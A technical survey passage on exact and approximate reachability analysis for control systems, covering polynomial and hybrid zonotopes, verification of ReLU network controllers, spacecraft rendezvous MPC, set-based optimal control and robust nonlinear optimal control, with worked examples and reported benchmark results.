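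Constrained polynomial zonotopes allow powers in both the expression for their points and their constraint equations. Dropping the equations gives a polynomial zonotope, and making all the terms linear gives a constrained zonotope (Gheorghe, Stoican and Alanwar, 2026, *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case*).

The equations allow intersections to be computed exactly. Suppose the states with y ≥ 0.5 are unsafe, and the reachable set is the arc of points (a, a²). Adding a new factor b and the equation a² − 0.25b = 0.75 restricts a² to values from 0.5 to 1. This leaves only the unsafe part of the arc, which is two separate pieces, one on each side. Since a is also the starting value of x, the equation shows which starting states lead to a violation.

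Exact propagation makes the set's representation grow rapidly. In Kochdumper and Althoff's *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020), a quadratic map turns a set with h generators into one with h² + 2h. Ten generators become 120 after one step, 14,640 after two and about 214 million after three, before terms with equal powers are combined.

### Piecewise-linear maps

A ReLU unit with input v outputs max(v, 0), so it is linear on each side of v = 0. A network of such units divides its input space into polytopes and is linear on each one. To compute the image of a polytope under a ReLU unit, a program cuts the polytope where v = 0 and applies the right linear map to each part. The result is a finite union of polytopes, and applying another piecewise-linear map to it gives another such union.

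The number of pieces can double at every step even when the controller has only one ReLU unit. An example is the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with u(k) = −4·max(x(k) − 0.5, 0), where the state starts anywhere between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 the next state is 2x, and above 0.5 it is 2 − 2x. Each half of the interval maps onto the whole interval, so the next step splits both images again. After ten steps there are 1,024 pieces, all equal to the interval from 0 to 1. A program could delete these duplicates without error, but in higher dimensions the pieces usually differ and overlap only in part.

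Star sets make the pieces easier to track. A star set has a centre, a list of basis vectors, and linear inequalities that limit the coefficients of those vectors. A linear map changes the centre and the vectors but not the inequalities. In the example, the starting set is x = s with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1. The ReLU unit splits it into two stars, one with the extra inequality s ≤ 0.5 and next state 2s, and the other with s ≥ 0.5 and next state 2 − 2s. The inequalities still refer to the starting state, so if a piece overlaps the unsafe states, the program can find which starting states lead there.

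Schilling and colleagues credit Xiang and colleagues with computing the reachable set exactly, as a union of polytopes, for piecewise-linear plants controlled by ReLU networks, and note that the number of polytopes may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The actual number depends heavily on how many inputs the network has. For example, *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each. Its 20 units have 1,048,576 combinations of on and off, but the network has at most 3,136 linear pieces, because ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions and the second layer can cut each of these into at most 56 pieces.

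### One binary variable per ReLU unit

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of these binary factors gives one constrained zonotope, so a set with 20 binary factors is a union of up to 1,048,576 of them. The program stores only one short list of matrices and doesn't have to list the pieces.

For an input v between −a and a, *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) builds a ReLU unit from one parallelogram and two shifted copies of it.

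1. Draw the parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). Its lower edge and its slanted right-hand edge together form the graph of max(v, 0).
2. Draw a copy shifted left and down by a. It touches the original only along the lower edge.
3. Draw a second copy shifted right by a. It touches the original only along the slanted edge.
4. Use one binary factor to choose between the copies, and require the point to lie both in the original and in the chosen copy.

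The construction takes four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations per unit. Linking each unit to the previous layer adds a third equation, so a network with N units needs 4N continuous factors, N binary factors and 3N equations. For the network with 20 units, these counts are 80, 20 and 60. The toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) builds this representation automatically.

The bound a has to be large enough, as *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) also points out. In the example with one unit, v = x − 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. With a = 0.4, the set would leave out every start below 0.1 or above 0.9. The computed next reachable set would then run from 0.2 to 1, so it would no longer enclose the true set, which runs from 0 to 1.

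For a linear plant, each time step requires intersecting the network's graph with the current reachable set and applying one linear map, and the storage grows by the same amount each time. After ten steps, the one-unit example needs 41 continuous factors, 10 binary factors and 40 equations, compared with 1,024 separate intervals. The network's graph does not depend on the set of starting states, so a program builds it only once.

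Constrained polynomial zonotopes can represent a ReLU unit without a binary factor. If p and q lie between 0 and a, and p·q = 0, then one of them is zero, so v = p − q implies that max(v, 0) = p. These sets can therefore also represent the exact reachable sets of polynomial plants with ReLU controllers in discrete time. However, the constraint p·q = 0 makes the set as hard to search as a binary factor would.

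| Family | Closed under | What grows | Work needed to find the largest value of a state variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | linear maps | generators | one sum |
| Polynomial zonotopes | polynomial maps | terms and their degree | maximise a polynomial over a box |
| Constrained polynomial zonotopes | polynomial and piecewise-linear maps | terms, degree and equations | maximise a polynomial under polynomial equations |
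| Unions of polytopes or star sets | piecewise-linear maps | pieces | one linear program per piece |
| Hybrid zonotopes | piecewise-linear maps | binary factors and equations | one mixed-integer linear program |

### The cost of an exact answer

In a mixed-integer linear program, some variables are binary, meaning they can take only two values. Solvers use branch and bound, which tries values for the binary variables and discards groups of choices that cannot improve the answer. In the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

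In *Successor Sets of Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), Siefert, Bird and colleagues computed all the sets for a system with two state variables over 12 steps in 0.02 seconds. But finding the largest magnitude of each state variable at every step took 23 seconds, and simplifying and plotting the sets took about ten minutes. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool, says that hybrid zonotopes only work for small networks so far.

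A better solver would help, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that did it in polynomial time for every network would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause requires at least one of several statements to be true, where a statement is a variable or its negation.

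- Each variable becomes an input xi between 0 and 1. Two ReLU units compute |2xi − 1|, which equals 1 only if xi is 0 or 1.
- Each clause gets one ReLU unit, which computes 1 − max(1 − s, 0). Here s adds xi for every variable in the clause and 1 − xi for every negated variable. The result is 1 only if s is at least 1.
- The output is the sum of all these terms.

The output can reach n + m if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Computing the largest output of a network with one hidden layer is therefore enough to solve the puzzle. The proof does not establish how fast the computing time must grow or imply that any particular controller is hard to verify.

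### Keeping the sets small

A program can simplify the representation of a set without changing the set by deleting empty pieces and redundant equations. When that is not enough, tools replace the set with a larger, simpler one, which reintroduces approximation error.

Suppose a tool stores only polynomials of degree two. After two steps of the map x − x², it has to replace 0.015625a³ − 0.00390625a⁴, which always lies between −0.0195 and 0.0157. A new independent factor b covers this range, and the set becomes

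0.1504 + 0.0781a − 0.0547a² + 0.0176b.

The enclosure runs from 0 to 0.196, while the true set runs from 0 to 0.1875. It is much tighter than the one from linearization, but it is no longer exact, and the connection between b and a is lost in all later steps.

Tools that store unions can merge pieces by taking their convex hull, but the hull also covers any gap between the pieces. Representing the hull exactly can also require a large set description, such as the constrained zonotope with 2,047 generators and 1,792 equations in the example from *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*.

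### A spacecraft controller checked exactly

*Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (Silva and Silvestre, 2026) avoids enlarging the sets because it needs only a few steps. A spacecraft starts 1.4 to 2 kilometres behind a target in low Earth orbit and has to reach a box that extends 20 metres to either side of the docking point. The model is linear, with three positions and three velocities, and the controller fires the thrusters once every 303 seconds.

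The controller uses explicit MPC, which solves the optimisation in advance for all states and gives a table of regions with a linear law in each. The verified version has a horizon of 11 steps and 11,854 regions. The reachability computation encodes the conditions for an optimal solution directly in a hybrid zonotope instead of listing the regions. This takes one binary factor for each inequality constraint, and each time step adds the same number again.

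Close to the docking point, no constraint is active, and the controller applies a single fixed gain. Within that region, Silva and Silvestre compute the largest set that the state can never leave once inside, which is a polytope with 18 faces. For each face, they solve a mixed-integer program to search for a reachable state beyond it. If there is none for any face, the reachable set is inside the polytope. Any state the program does find is reachable in the model, because the sets are exact.

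All starting states are inside after four steps, or about 20 minutes. From then on the system is linear and stable, so a finite computation proves convergence for all time.

The proof also allows for a disturbance at every step. Adding a box of disturbances to a hybrid zonotope is exact and creates no new binary factors. Silva and Silvestre chose the box by comparing the linear model with a detailed orbital simulation from a grid of states, taking the largest differences, and adding a margin of 25%. Even when they made the disturbance five times as large, an error of 10 to 16 metres per step, all states were inside the polytope after six steps. The error could be larger between grid points, but the fivefold increase leaves a large margin for that.

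The theorem requires the optimiser to plan within a corridor narrower than the real one by the size of the disturbance. The run with disturbances used the full corridor, and its reachable sets cross the edge by up to 15.7 metres. Silva and Silvestre describe this overshoot as the margin that the narrower corridor would reserve. The proof also covers only the moments when the thrusters fire, not the five minutes between firings.

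A second version of the controller, with 51 steps and 131,131 regions, occupies 10.5 megabytes and takes under 300 nanoseconds to evaluate on a desktop processor. Such a table fits on the computer of a small satellite, but the reachability proof is for the version with 11 steps. The paper reports how long the tables took to build but not how long the mixed-integer programs took, so it does not show how far the method would scale.

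### Exact operations on an uncertain model

In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) study systems whose equations are unknown. They use measured states and inputs, along with a known bound on the noise, to compute a set of models that contains every model consistent with the data. They then multiply a set of matrices by a set of states to get the next reachable set.

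Suppose a system has one state, 1 + 0.5b, and an unknown coefficient, 0.9 + 0.1a, where a and b each range over [-1, 1]. Their product is 0.9 + 0.1a + 0.45b + 0.05ab, which ranges from 0.4 to 1.5. A zonotope cannot include the ab term, so a new independent factor has to replace ab, which lowers the bottom of the range to 0.3. Constrained polynomial zonotopes keep the term, and Zhang and colleagues prove that these sets can represent such products exactly, including any equations on the factors.

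They use "exact" only for these set operations. The set of models generally contains wrong models as well as the right one, so the computed sets contain the real system's reachable set but are generally larger. New data can shrink the set of models, because the program intersects the old set with the one from the new measurements. If the system is a known polynomial, the method gives the reachable set itself unless the result is simplified. Their program does simplify it over several steps, which is the only source of overestimation in this case.

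One test uses a linear system with five state variables and one input. The other uses a polynomial system with two state variables and two inputs, with 140 measurements from 20 short trajectories. Zhang and colleagues timed only the first step, so that simplification would not affect the comparison:

| System | Known model | Unknown model, exact products | Unknown model, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
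| Linear, five states | 0.003 s | 0.022 s | 0.006 s |
| Polynomial, two states | 0.008 s | 2.0 s | 0.004 s |

The earlier method, by Alanwar and colleagues, uses convex sets, which it replaces with intervals when the system is polynomial. The exact products gave visibly tighter sets but took about 450 times as long to compute for the polynomial system. With the known polynomial model, all 500 random simulations stayed inside the computed sets, and some ended on the boundary.

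### Sines, tanh and continuous time

A sine is neither polynomial nor piecewise linear, so none of these families is closed under it. The system that Siefert and colleagues timed contains one:

x1(k+1) = x1 + 0.1·x2, x2(k+1) = sin(x1) + x2 + 0.1u.

They replace the sine between −4 and 4 with 20 straight segments and add an interval that covers the difference. With segments 0.4 wide, the difference is at most 0.4²/8 = 0.02. The controller is piecewise linear and is represented exactly, but the reachable sets are enclosures because the sine is approximated. Halving the segment width divides the bound by four and doubles the number of binary factors for the sine, from 20 to 40 per time step.

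The same method works for networks with tanh units but needs more binary factors. With 20 segments per unit, a 20-unit tanh network needs 400 binary factors per time step, whereas a ReLU network of that size needs 20. Schilling and colleagues describe another approach, used by the tool Verisig, which converts a network with smooth sigmoid units into a sequence of differential equations and then encloses their solutions with a tool for nonlinear systems.

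Closure usually fails in continuous time, even for polynomial systems. For example, x' = x² has the solution x0/(1 − x0·t), which is not a polynomial in x0. Linear plants are an exception if the input stays constant between control steps, because the state at the next step is then a linear function of the current state and input. This is why the spacecraft's reachable sets could be exact at those steps, although the states between steps still need an enclosure.

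For nonlinear plants in continuous time, Schilling and colleagues use enclosures throughout. They represent the plant's states with Taylor models (a polynomial plus an interval for the remainder) and use zonotopes for the network. Converting a Taylor model into a zonotope loses information. For example, the polynomials 0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7 and 0.6b² + 0.3a + 0.8b + 1.2 describe a curved set. The conversion replaces each squared term with an interval from 0 to 0.6, which gives the eight-sided zonotope from the first section, with centre (2, 1.5).

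Making this conversion in both directions at every control step would soon introduce enough error to make the sets useless. Schilling and colleagues therefore keep the polynomials for the plant's state and replace only the control inputs after each evaluation of the network. Their tool was the first to analyse every benchmark problem in an annual competition for neural-network control systems.

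## Optimising a controller over a whole set of solutions

Lew and colleagues' spacecraft controller adjusts its plan until the hull of the reachable set stays within every limit, but it keeps a fixed feedback gain, which determines how far a disturbance can push the state. Schürmann and Althoff optimise the plan and the gain together to minimise the size of the final reachable set. Their method searches for a controller with quick, approximate calculations and then proves that the controller is safe with a rigorous enclosure, so it is not free of approximation error.

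The size of the final set is measured by the 1-norm of its worst state, which adds up that state's absolute deviations from the desired end state in all coordinates. The maximum norm counts only the largest deviation, so if a constraint kept a set one metre wide, reducing its height from 0.5 metres to 0.1 would not improve the objective.

### Three forerunners from 2017

Schürmann and Althoff published three earlier versions in 2017. One computes an optimal input sequence for every corner of the initial set and mixes these sequences for the states in between. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, so an eight-dimensional box needs 256 sequences.

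In *Guaranteeing Constraints of Disturbed Nonlinear Systems Using Set-Based Optimal Control*, Schürmann and Althoff replaced the corners with generators, so the same box needs only nine sequences, one for the centre and one for each generator. The controller applies each sequence for a short interval without feedback, then measures the state again. It takes ten measurements during a one-second turn and cannot correct disturbances between them.

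In *Optimal Control of Sets of Solutions to Formally Guarantee Constraints*, Schürmann and Althoff added continuous feedback by running a reachability computation inside the optimisation, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. The optimiser must then compute a reachable set for every controller it tries, which was fast enough for linear systems but too slow for nonlinear ones.

### The method step by step

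The 2021 version combines the generator inputs with optimised feedback and makes the search small enough for nonlinear systems. The initial set is a zonotope that contains every state the sensors might measure.

1. **Steer the centre.** A nonlinear program finds inputs that bring the centre of the initial set as close as possible to the desired end state, ignoring disturbances. This step uses the true nonlinear dynamics.
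2. **Linearise.** The program divides the resulting reference trajectory into short periods and computes a linear model at the middle of each one.
3. **Steer the generators.** A single linear program finds one input sequence for each generator, chosen to shrink that generator as much as possible by the final time.
4. **Tune the feedback.** A second nonlinear program adjusts the feedback gains, with the reachable set of the closed loop in its cost and constraints.
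5. **Verify.** A reachability tool encloses all trajectories of the nonlinear system under the finished controller.

The control law is

u = uc(t) + Σ αi·ui(t) + K(t)·(x(t) − xff(t)).

Here uc is the input sequence for the centre, ui is the sequence for generator i, and αi is the factor of that generator in the measured starting state. The feedback corrects deviations from xff, the trajectory planned for this starting state.

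Planning separately for each state allows a stronger feedback gain. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with inputs between −1 and 1, disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1, and starting states between −1.5 and 1.5. The goal is to reach zero in two steps. An ordinary tracking controller u = −Kx with one gain for both steps is limited to K = 2/3, because a larger gain would exceed the input limit when starting at 1.5. Its final set runs from −0.3 to 0.3. With generator inputs, a start at 1.5 gets a planned input of −0.75 at each step, and the feedback only has to correct the disturbance. With a gain of 1, the total input then has magnitude at most 0.85, and the final set runs from −0.1 to 0.1.

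Each step must leave some input capacity for later steps, so Schürmann and Althoff use nested limits, with the tightest for the reference trajectory. Later steps can use any capacity that earlier steps leave unused. If the reference may use 60% of the steering range but needs only 20%, the remaining 80% is still available. Classical tube-based MPC, which keeps the state in a tube around a planned trajectory, reserves a fixed share for feedback and would waste the 40% that the reference did not need.

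The optimiser keeps the search over feedback gains small by choosing the weights of an LQR controller, one for each state variable and one for each input, instead of the entries of the gain matrix K. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the gain unchanged, so one weight can be fixed at 1. This leaves n + m − 1 variables for n states and m inputs. A platoon with eight states and four inputs has 11 variables, compared with 32 entries in a single gain matrix.

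### Why the cost splits over the generators

Suppose the linear model takes a starting state x and an input sequence u to the final state Āx + B̄u. A starting state x = c + Σ αi·gi receives the inputs uc + Σ αi·ui. Its final deviation from the desired end state xf is therefore

e + Σ αi·hi, with e = Āc + B̄uc − xf and hi = Āgi + B̄ui.

The worst starting state maximises the 1-norm of this expression over all factors between −1 and 1. With p generators, finding it directly could mean checking 2^p combinations. The triangle inequality avoids this:

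‖e + Σ αi·hi‖₁ ≤ ‖e‖₁ + Σ ‖hi‖₁.

The right-hand side no longer contains the factors, and each generator contributes a separate term that depends only on its own inputs. In the 2021 method, the reference trajectory already provides the inputs for the centre, so the linear program minimises only the generators' terms plus a small penalty on the inputs. The size of the centre's input plus the sizes of all the generator inputs must stay within the input limits at every moment.

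The triangle inequality holds for every norm, so the inequality also holds for the 2-norm, although Schürmann and Althoff say it does not. It fails only if the norm is squared, since (1 + 1)² is 4 but 1² + 1² is 2. The 1-norm still has two advantages. First, a program can replace each absolute value |z| with a new variable s and the conditions −s ≤ z ≤ s, which keeps the problem linear. Second, the bound is easy to interpret. The largest deviation in any one coordinate over the whole set is exactly the centre's deviation plus the absolute contributions of the generators, and the right-hand side is the sum of these over all coordinates.

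The bound is therefore too high only when different states are the worst in different coordinates. If e = 0 and the final generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the final set is a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The worst 1-norm in the set is 2, but the bound is 4, which is the 1-norm of the corner (2, 2) of the surrounding box. Minimising the bound thus minimises the box around the set, which is suitable when the target is also a box.

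### Where the approximations are

None of the sets in Schürmann and Althoff's procedure is exact, because exact reachable sets cannot be computed for most systems. The linear program uses linearised dynamics and checks the constraints only at the sampling times. The optimiser tunes the feedback using a simplified reachability calculation, so the set it minimises may not contain all reachable states.

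These errors cannot make an unsafe controller look safe, because the final check does not rely on the earlier calculations. It encloses all the states the nonlinear system can reach over whole time intervals, including the effects of all disturbances and measurement errors, and the controller counts as safe only if this enclosure respects every limit. If the check fails, the designer has to change the settings and start again, but this happens before deployment and wastes only computing time. The errors can still lead the optimiser to a worse controller than it could have found.

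The nonlinear programs find local optima at best, so a different starting guess might lead to a better controller. There is also no bound on the number of iterations. Each evaluation of a trial controller takes time proportional to about n³, which grows much more slowly than a grid does. The finished controller needs only a table of matrices and, at each step, two matrix-vector multiplications and a few additions.

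### Motion primitives

Computing a controller can take minutes, which is too long while a car is driving, so Schürmann and Althoff compute controllers in advance for short manoeuvres such as "turn left" or "drive straight". Each manoeuvre, called a motion primitive, consists of an initial set, a controller, a verified tube and a final set. A second primitive can follow a first if the final set of the first lies inside the initial set of the second, because the second can then start from any state in which the first can end.

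A maneuver automaton stores the primitives and the permitted transitions between them. While the car drives, a planner searches for a sequence of primitives whose tubes avoid other traffic. The search is discrete and needs no new reachability computation. The optimisation left out obstacles because nobody knows in advance where other vehicles will be, so the search handles them.

The method minimises the final set because small final sets and large initial sets permit more transitions between primitives. If three one-second primitives can all follow each other, they form 59,049 ten-second sequences that require only three verified computations. The dynamics of a simple car model do not depend on position or heading, so the planner can shift and rotate each primitive and needs separate versions only for different speeds. Schürmann and Althoff cite simulations by other researchers in which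 20 primitives were enough for an autonomous vehicle in certain environments.

Schürmann (2022), in *Using Reachability Analysis in Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems*, also uses verified controllers as a safety net for unverified ones. The thesis reports an implementation on a robot arm and simulations of a car based on real driving data.

### Four tests

Schürmann and Althoff tested the method on four problems, using a laptop with a dual-core processor:

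| Test | States | Computing time | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon of four vehicles | 8 | about 1 minute | 2017 feedback method, about five times slower | much smaller final sets |
| Car turning left | 4 | about 2 minutes | 2017 generator method | final set fits inside the shifted initial set |
| Unstable system with a cubic term | 2 | under 30 seconds | tube-based MPC | set shrinks towards the origin |
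| Double lane change | 4 | not reported | earlier motion primitives | smaller reachable sets |

In the platoon test, four vehicles had to speed up from about 20 to 22 metres per second within one second while keeping a safe distance. Each could accelerate or brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, against disturbances of up to 1. Ordinary LQR was not enough in the 2017 study of the same problem. When Schürmann and Althoff tuned the weights by hand so that LQR respected the limits, the final set was larger than the initial set. Weights that made the final set fit inside the initial set required more than twice the permitted acceleration.

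The car had to change its heading by 0.2 radians in one second at 20 metres per second. The disturbances were four times as large as in the 2017 test, up to 2 metres per second squared in acceleration and 0.08 radians per second in turning rate. The older controller produced a very large final set. With the new controller, 200 random simulations filled a large part of the enclosure for speed and heading and almost all of the enclosure for position, so the position enclosure has little slack.

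The comparison with tube-based MPC used the system

x1' = −x1 + 2x2 + 0.5u, x2' = −3x1 + 4x2 − 0.25x2³ − 2u + w,

with u between −2 and 2 and w between −0.1 and 0.1. The tube in the earlier study has a fixed size, given by a set that a feedback controller can keep the state inside. Schürmann and Althoff started from a set that contains this one, and their reachable set shrank to a small region around the origin. The test compares only the sizes of the sets. Tube-based MPC can also replan from a new state, which a single precomputed manoeuvre cannot do.

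The lane change used a car model whose disturbance and sensor error ranges had been widened until it reproduced recorded test drives. It included a limit on the combined braking and cornering force of the tyres. A planner chose a trajectory with a simple point-mass model and matched it with primitives lasting two seconds each. Each primitive's final set fitted inside the initial set of the next.

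### Putting the linearization error into the optimisation

Precomputed primitives cover only the manoeuvres that someone has prepared. Controllers that plan while the machine is moving usually optimise one trajectory, linearise the dynamics along it, compute a tube around it with the linear model, and then tighten the constraints by the width of the tube. As in the Hopf formula example, ignoring the linearisation error can make an unsafe system look safe.

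How much this matters depends on the feedback gain. Let x(k+1) = a·x(k) + x(k)² + w(k), starting at zero, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and suppose the feedback gain determines a. With a = 0.5, the linear model, which omits x(k)², predicts that the state stays between −0.2 and 0.2. In fact, a constant disturbance of 0.1 takes the state past 0.2 at the third step and past 1 at the thirteenth, after which it grows without limit. With a = 0.2, the state never exceeds about 0.155, slightly more than the 0.125 the linear model predicts. Accounting for the squared term in the design would lead to a = 0.2 rather than a = 0.5.

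System level synthesis makes it easier to optimise the feedback. The optimiser directly chooses how the inputs respond to each past disturbance, instead of choosing a gain. The controller can calculate each disturbance afterwards from the difference between the measured and the predicted state. For x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), let φ1 and φ2 be the responses of the next two inputs to a disturbance of size 1. The effect of that disturbance on the next three states is 1, 1 + φ1 and 1 + φ1 + φ2. With a gain K, it is 1, 1 − K and (1 − K)². The responses enter linearly, so the whole problem is convex for a linear system, while the powers of K make the same problem nonconvex. For a linear model with box-shaped disturbances, the resulting zonotopes are the exact reachable sets. The method needs many variables, because every pair of a disturbance and a later input has its own matrix.

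Leeman, Köhler and colleagues extended this approach to nonlinear systems in *Robust nonlinear optimal control via system level synthesis* (2025). They treat the linearization error as a further disturbance that grows with the size of the tube, so the optimiser can choose a trajectory and feedback that keep the error small. Their error bound uses the largest curvature of the dynamics anywhere in the permitted region. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating this maximum from samples takes more than seven minutes. The estimate can fall below the true maximum, and even the true maximum is larger than necessary near most trajectories.

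#### Tighter error bounds on a graphics processor

Fang and colleagues compute a rigorous bound near the current trajectory. The usual method, conservative linearization, bounds each second derivative of the dynamics over the entire box of possible states. Fang and colleagues instead move from the nominal point to the actual state one coordinate at a time, so many second derivatives need bounding only over a smaller box, in which some coordinates are still at their nominal values.

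For f(x, y) = x²y linearized at the origin, with x and y between −1 and 1, the true linearization error lies between −1 and 1. The usual method gives −3 to 3. Moving x first and then y gives −2 to 2, while moving y first gives −1 to 1, which is exact. The order of the coordinates matters, but Fang and colleagues prove that the new bound is never looser than the usual one if the nominal point is at the centre of the box. They also keep track of the sign of squared terms. For f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the usual method gives an error between −1 and 1, while theirs gives 0 to 1. The tube can then shift to one side instead of widening in both directions.

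If a neural network describes the dynamics, its second derivatives are hard to bound. Fang and colleagues use CROWN, a tool from the same family as α,β-CROWN, to find linear functions that lie above and below the network's output over the box. Subtracting the linear model from both functions gives an interval for the error.

The solver alternates between improving the trajectory under tightened constraints, recomputing the feedback, and updating the error bounds and the tube. If a trajectory and its feedback satisfy all the constraints of the combined problem, the tube provably contains every state that the nonlinear discrete-time model can reach. The problem can be very large. For 14 quadrotors with 168 state variables in total and a horizon of 25 steps, there are 300 matrices of input responses with 9,408 entries each.

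On a satellite with seven state variables, the tubes were on average 20% smaller than those of Leeman and colleagues and 4% larger than tubes that ignored the linearization error. For a learned model of a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, including the error made the tubes 99% larger. These larger tubes contained all simulated trajectories, whereas some trajectories left the tubes that ignored the error. Adding a penalty on the error to the cost function made the tubes 8% smaller. The computation treats the network as the true dynamics, so it does not cover the difference between the network and a real block.

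| System | States | Time per iteration | Time between control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 7 | 15 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 20 ms | 150 ms |
| Eight coupled quadrotors | 96 | 88 ms | 100 ms |
| Block pushing, neural model | 5 | 762 ms | 1,000 ms |

The reported speed of 67 solutions per second is for a single iteration on the satellite, while the benchmarks allowed up to 100 iterations. A controller that runs one iteration per control step can keep up with all of these systems, but one iteration may not be enough to satisfy the constraints, and the proof applies only once they hold. For the 96-dimensional system, the error bounds took longer to compute than the rest of the solver, and their computation time grows faster with the dimension.

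#### Checking at the end of every iteration

In *Robust Optimal Control Using Set-based Reachability Analysis*, Schäfer and Althoff guarantee safety by checking the controller after computing it, as in the method with motion primitives. Each iteration optimises a trajectory with tightened constraints, then computes feedback gains that shrink the tube in the directions where a constraint is active. It then encloses the reachable sets, including the linearization error, and tests them against the constraints. The trajectory and gain computations use several approximations, but any controller that passes the test is safe for the discrete-time model.

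An earlier method by Messerer and Diehl neglects the linearization error and only approximates how disturbances spread. In tests on a mass on a spring, a unicycle robot and a planar quadrotor, the controllers with guaranteed safety scored 0.8% to 1.9% worse on the control objective than those from the earlier method. They never violated a constraint in 1,000 simulations with random disturbances, while the earlier method did so in 20.5% of the runs for the mass and 6.7% for the unicycle. The guarantee took more computation. For the unicycle, which needs a new input every 0.1 seconds, an iteration took 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.10 for the earlier method.

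This method and that of Fang and colleagues start from a single known state, whereas Schürmann and Althoff's method starts from a whole set, which lets its controllers be chained in advance.

### When a convex relaxation loses nothing

According to Schürmann and Althoff, no efficient method finds globally optimal controllers for disturbed nonlinear systems in general. Vinod, Kamath and colleagues (2025) give such a method for a special class, without linearising the dynamics, in *Set-based lossless convexification for a class of robust nonlinear optimal control problems*.

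Their main example is a drone with a limited battery. The drone's position and velocity follow linear equations, but a seventh state variable b adds up the thrust it has used:

b(k+1) = b(k) + ‖u(k)‖.

This equation makes the problem nonconvex. The relaxation replaces ‖u‖ with a new input σ and requires only that σ ≥ ‖u‖, which makes the dynamics linear and the constraints convex. But it also allows the drone to record more thrust than it uses, which is physically meaningless. The solution is therefore useful only if σ equals ‖u‖ at the optimum, in which case the relaxation is lossless.

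Whether this happens depends on the constraints. If b must stay below a budget, recording extra thrust never helps. But suppose b starts at zero and must be at least 1 after one step. The true problem then requires a thrust of at least 1, while the relaxed problem allows u = 0 and σ = 1, which records the required thrust without producing any.

Vinod and colleagues give a set of conditions that are easy to check:

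- One part of the state follows linear dynamics and does not depend on the other part.
- The other part only accumulates, and each step adds terms from the linear part, the inputs and convex functions of both.
- The stage and final costs depend only on the linear part.
- The accumulating variables have separate upper and lower limits. The lower limit is the smallest value that the added convex terms can take, which is zero for thrust.

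The cost must also include a small positive multiple α of the convex terms, so that reducing σ always lowers the cost. This changes the original problem slightly, but Vinod and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss, which shrinks as α does. However, a very small α can cause numerical trouble.

The method works backwards from the goal. At each step it computes the set of all pairs of a state and a cost for which the controller can reach the goal at no more than that cost, whatever the disturbance. To allow for the disturbance, it first shrinks the set for the following time step. For example, if the next state must lie between −1 and 1 and the disturbance is at most 0.2, the controller has to aim for a value between −0.8 and 0.8. While the drone flies, the controller chooses each input by solving a small convex problem for a single step. Under the conditions above, the backward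 reachable sets of the nonlinear system are convex, so a convex description can be exact.

If the costs and the nonlinear terms are also piecewise linear, polytopes can represent all these sets exactly. In practice, eliminating the inputs from a polytope becomes numerically unreliable above about four dimensions. Vinod and colleagues therefore use constrained zonotopes, for which the operation that shrinks a set can in general only be approximated from the inside. They also replace curved functions such as ‖u‖ with polytopes built from a finite number of points. They call the result "almost lossless". Both approximations are conservative, but they can make the method reject a problem that has a solution.

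This happened in the drone test, where the drone had 30 steps of 0.1 seconds to fly past a target and reach its destination, in wind that could accelerate it by up to 0.25 on each axis. When the drone had already used 5 units of its thrust budget of about 62, the program found no solution with 60 points for each curved function, but it found one with 360. With 360 points, σ differed from the true thrust by at most 0.5% of the maximum thrust in 90% of the steps.

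The finer version took 41 seconds to compute the sets and about 36 to 44 seconds to choose the inputs for a three-second flight. Even with 60 points, choosing the inputs took between 6 and 9 seconds, so this Python implementation was too slow to control a real drone. Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Optimal Control for Autonomous Precision Landing via Set-based Dynamic Programming*, present a version for landing spacecraft that they say can run in real time. This version also chooses the best duration for the landing.

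The calculation is exact if all the constraints are polytopes and there is no uncertainty. With uncertain navigation and thrust, it is conservative, and its guarantee is probabilistic because the bounded disturbance sets come from random errors. The thrust is constant during each step, so it stays within its limits throughout, but the calculation enforces the limits on the state only at the time steps.

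## Training a neural controller with reachable sets

Schürmann and Althoff tune the weights of an LQR controller with an optimiser whose objective includes the size of a reachable set. The same idea works for neural controllers. Training adjusts a network's thousands of weights by following the gradient of a loss, so adding the size of a reachable set to that loss makes training shrink the set too. As in Schürmann and Althoff's method, a rough enclosure of the set is enough during training, because a separate calculation checks the finished controller.

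### Correcting actions from outside the network

An earlier paper, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022), leaves the network unchanged and adds a shield that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. At each decision, the shield uses a single reachable set that covers all permitted actions over a short horizon. The set is a polynomial zonotope, so the factors that describe an action also appear in the description of the states it leads to.

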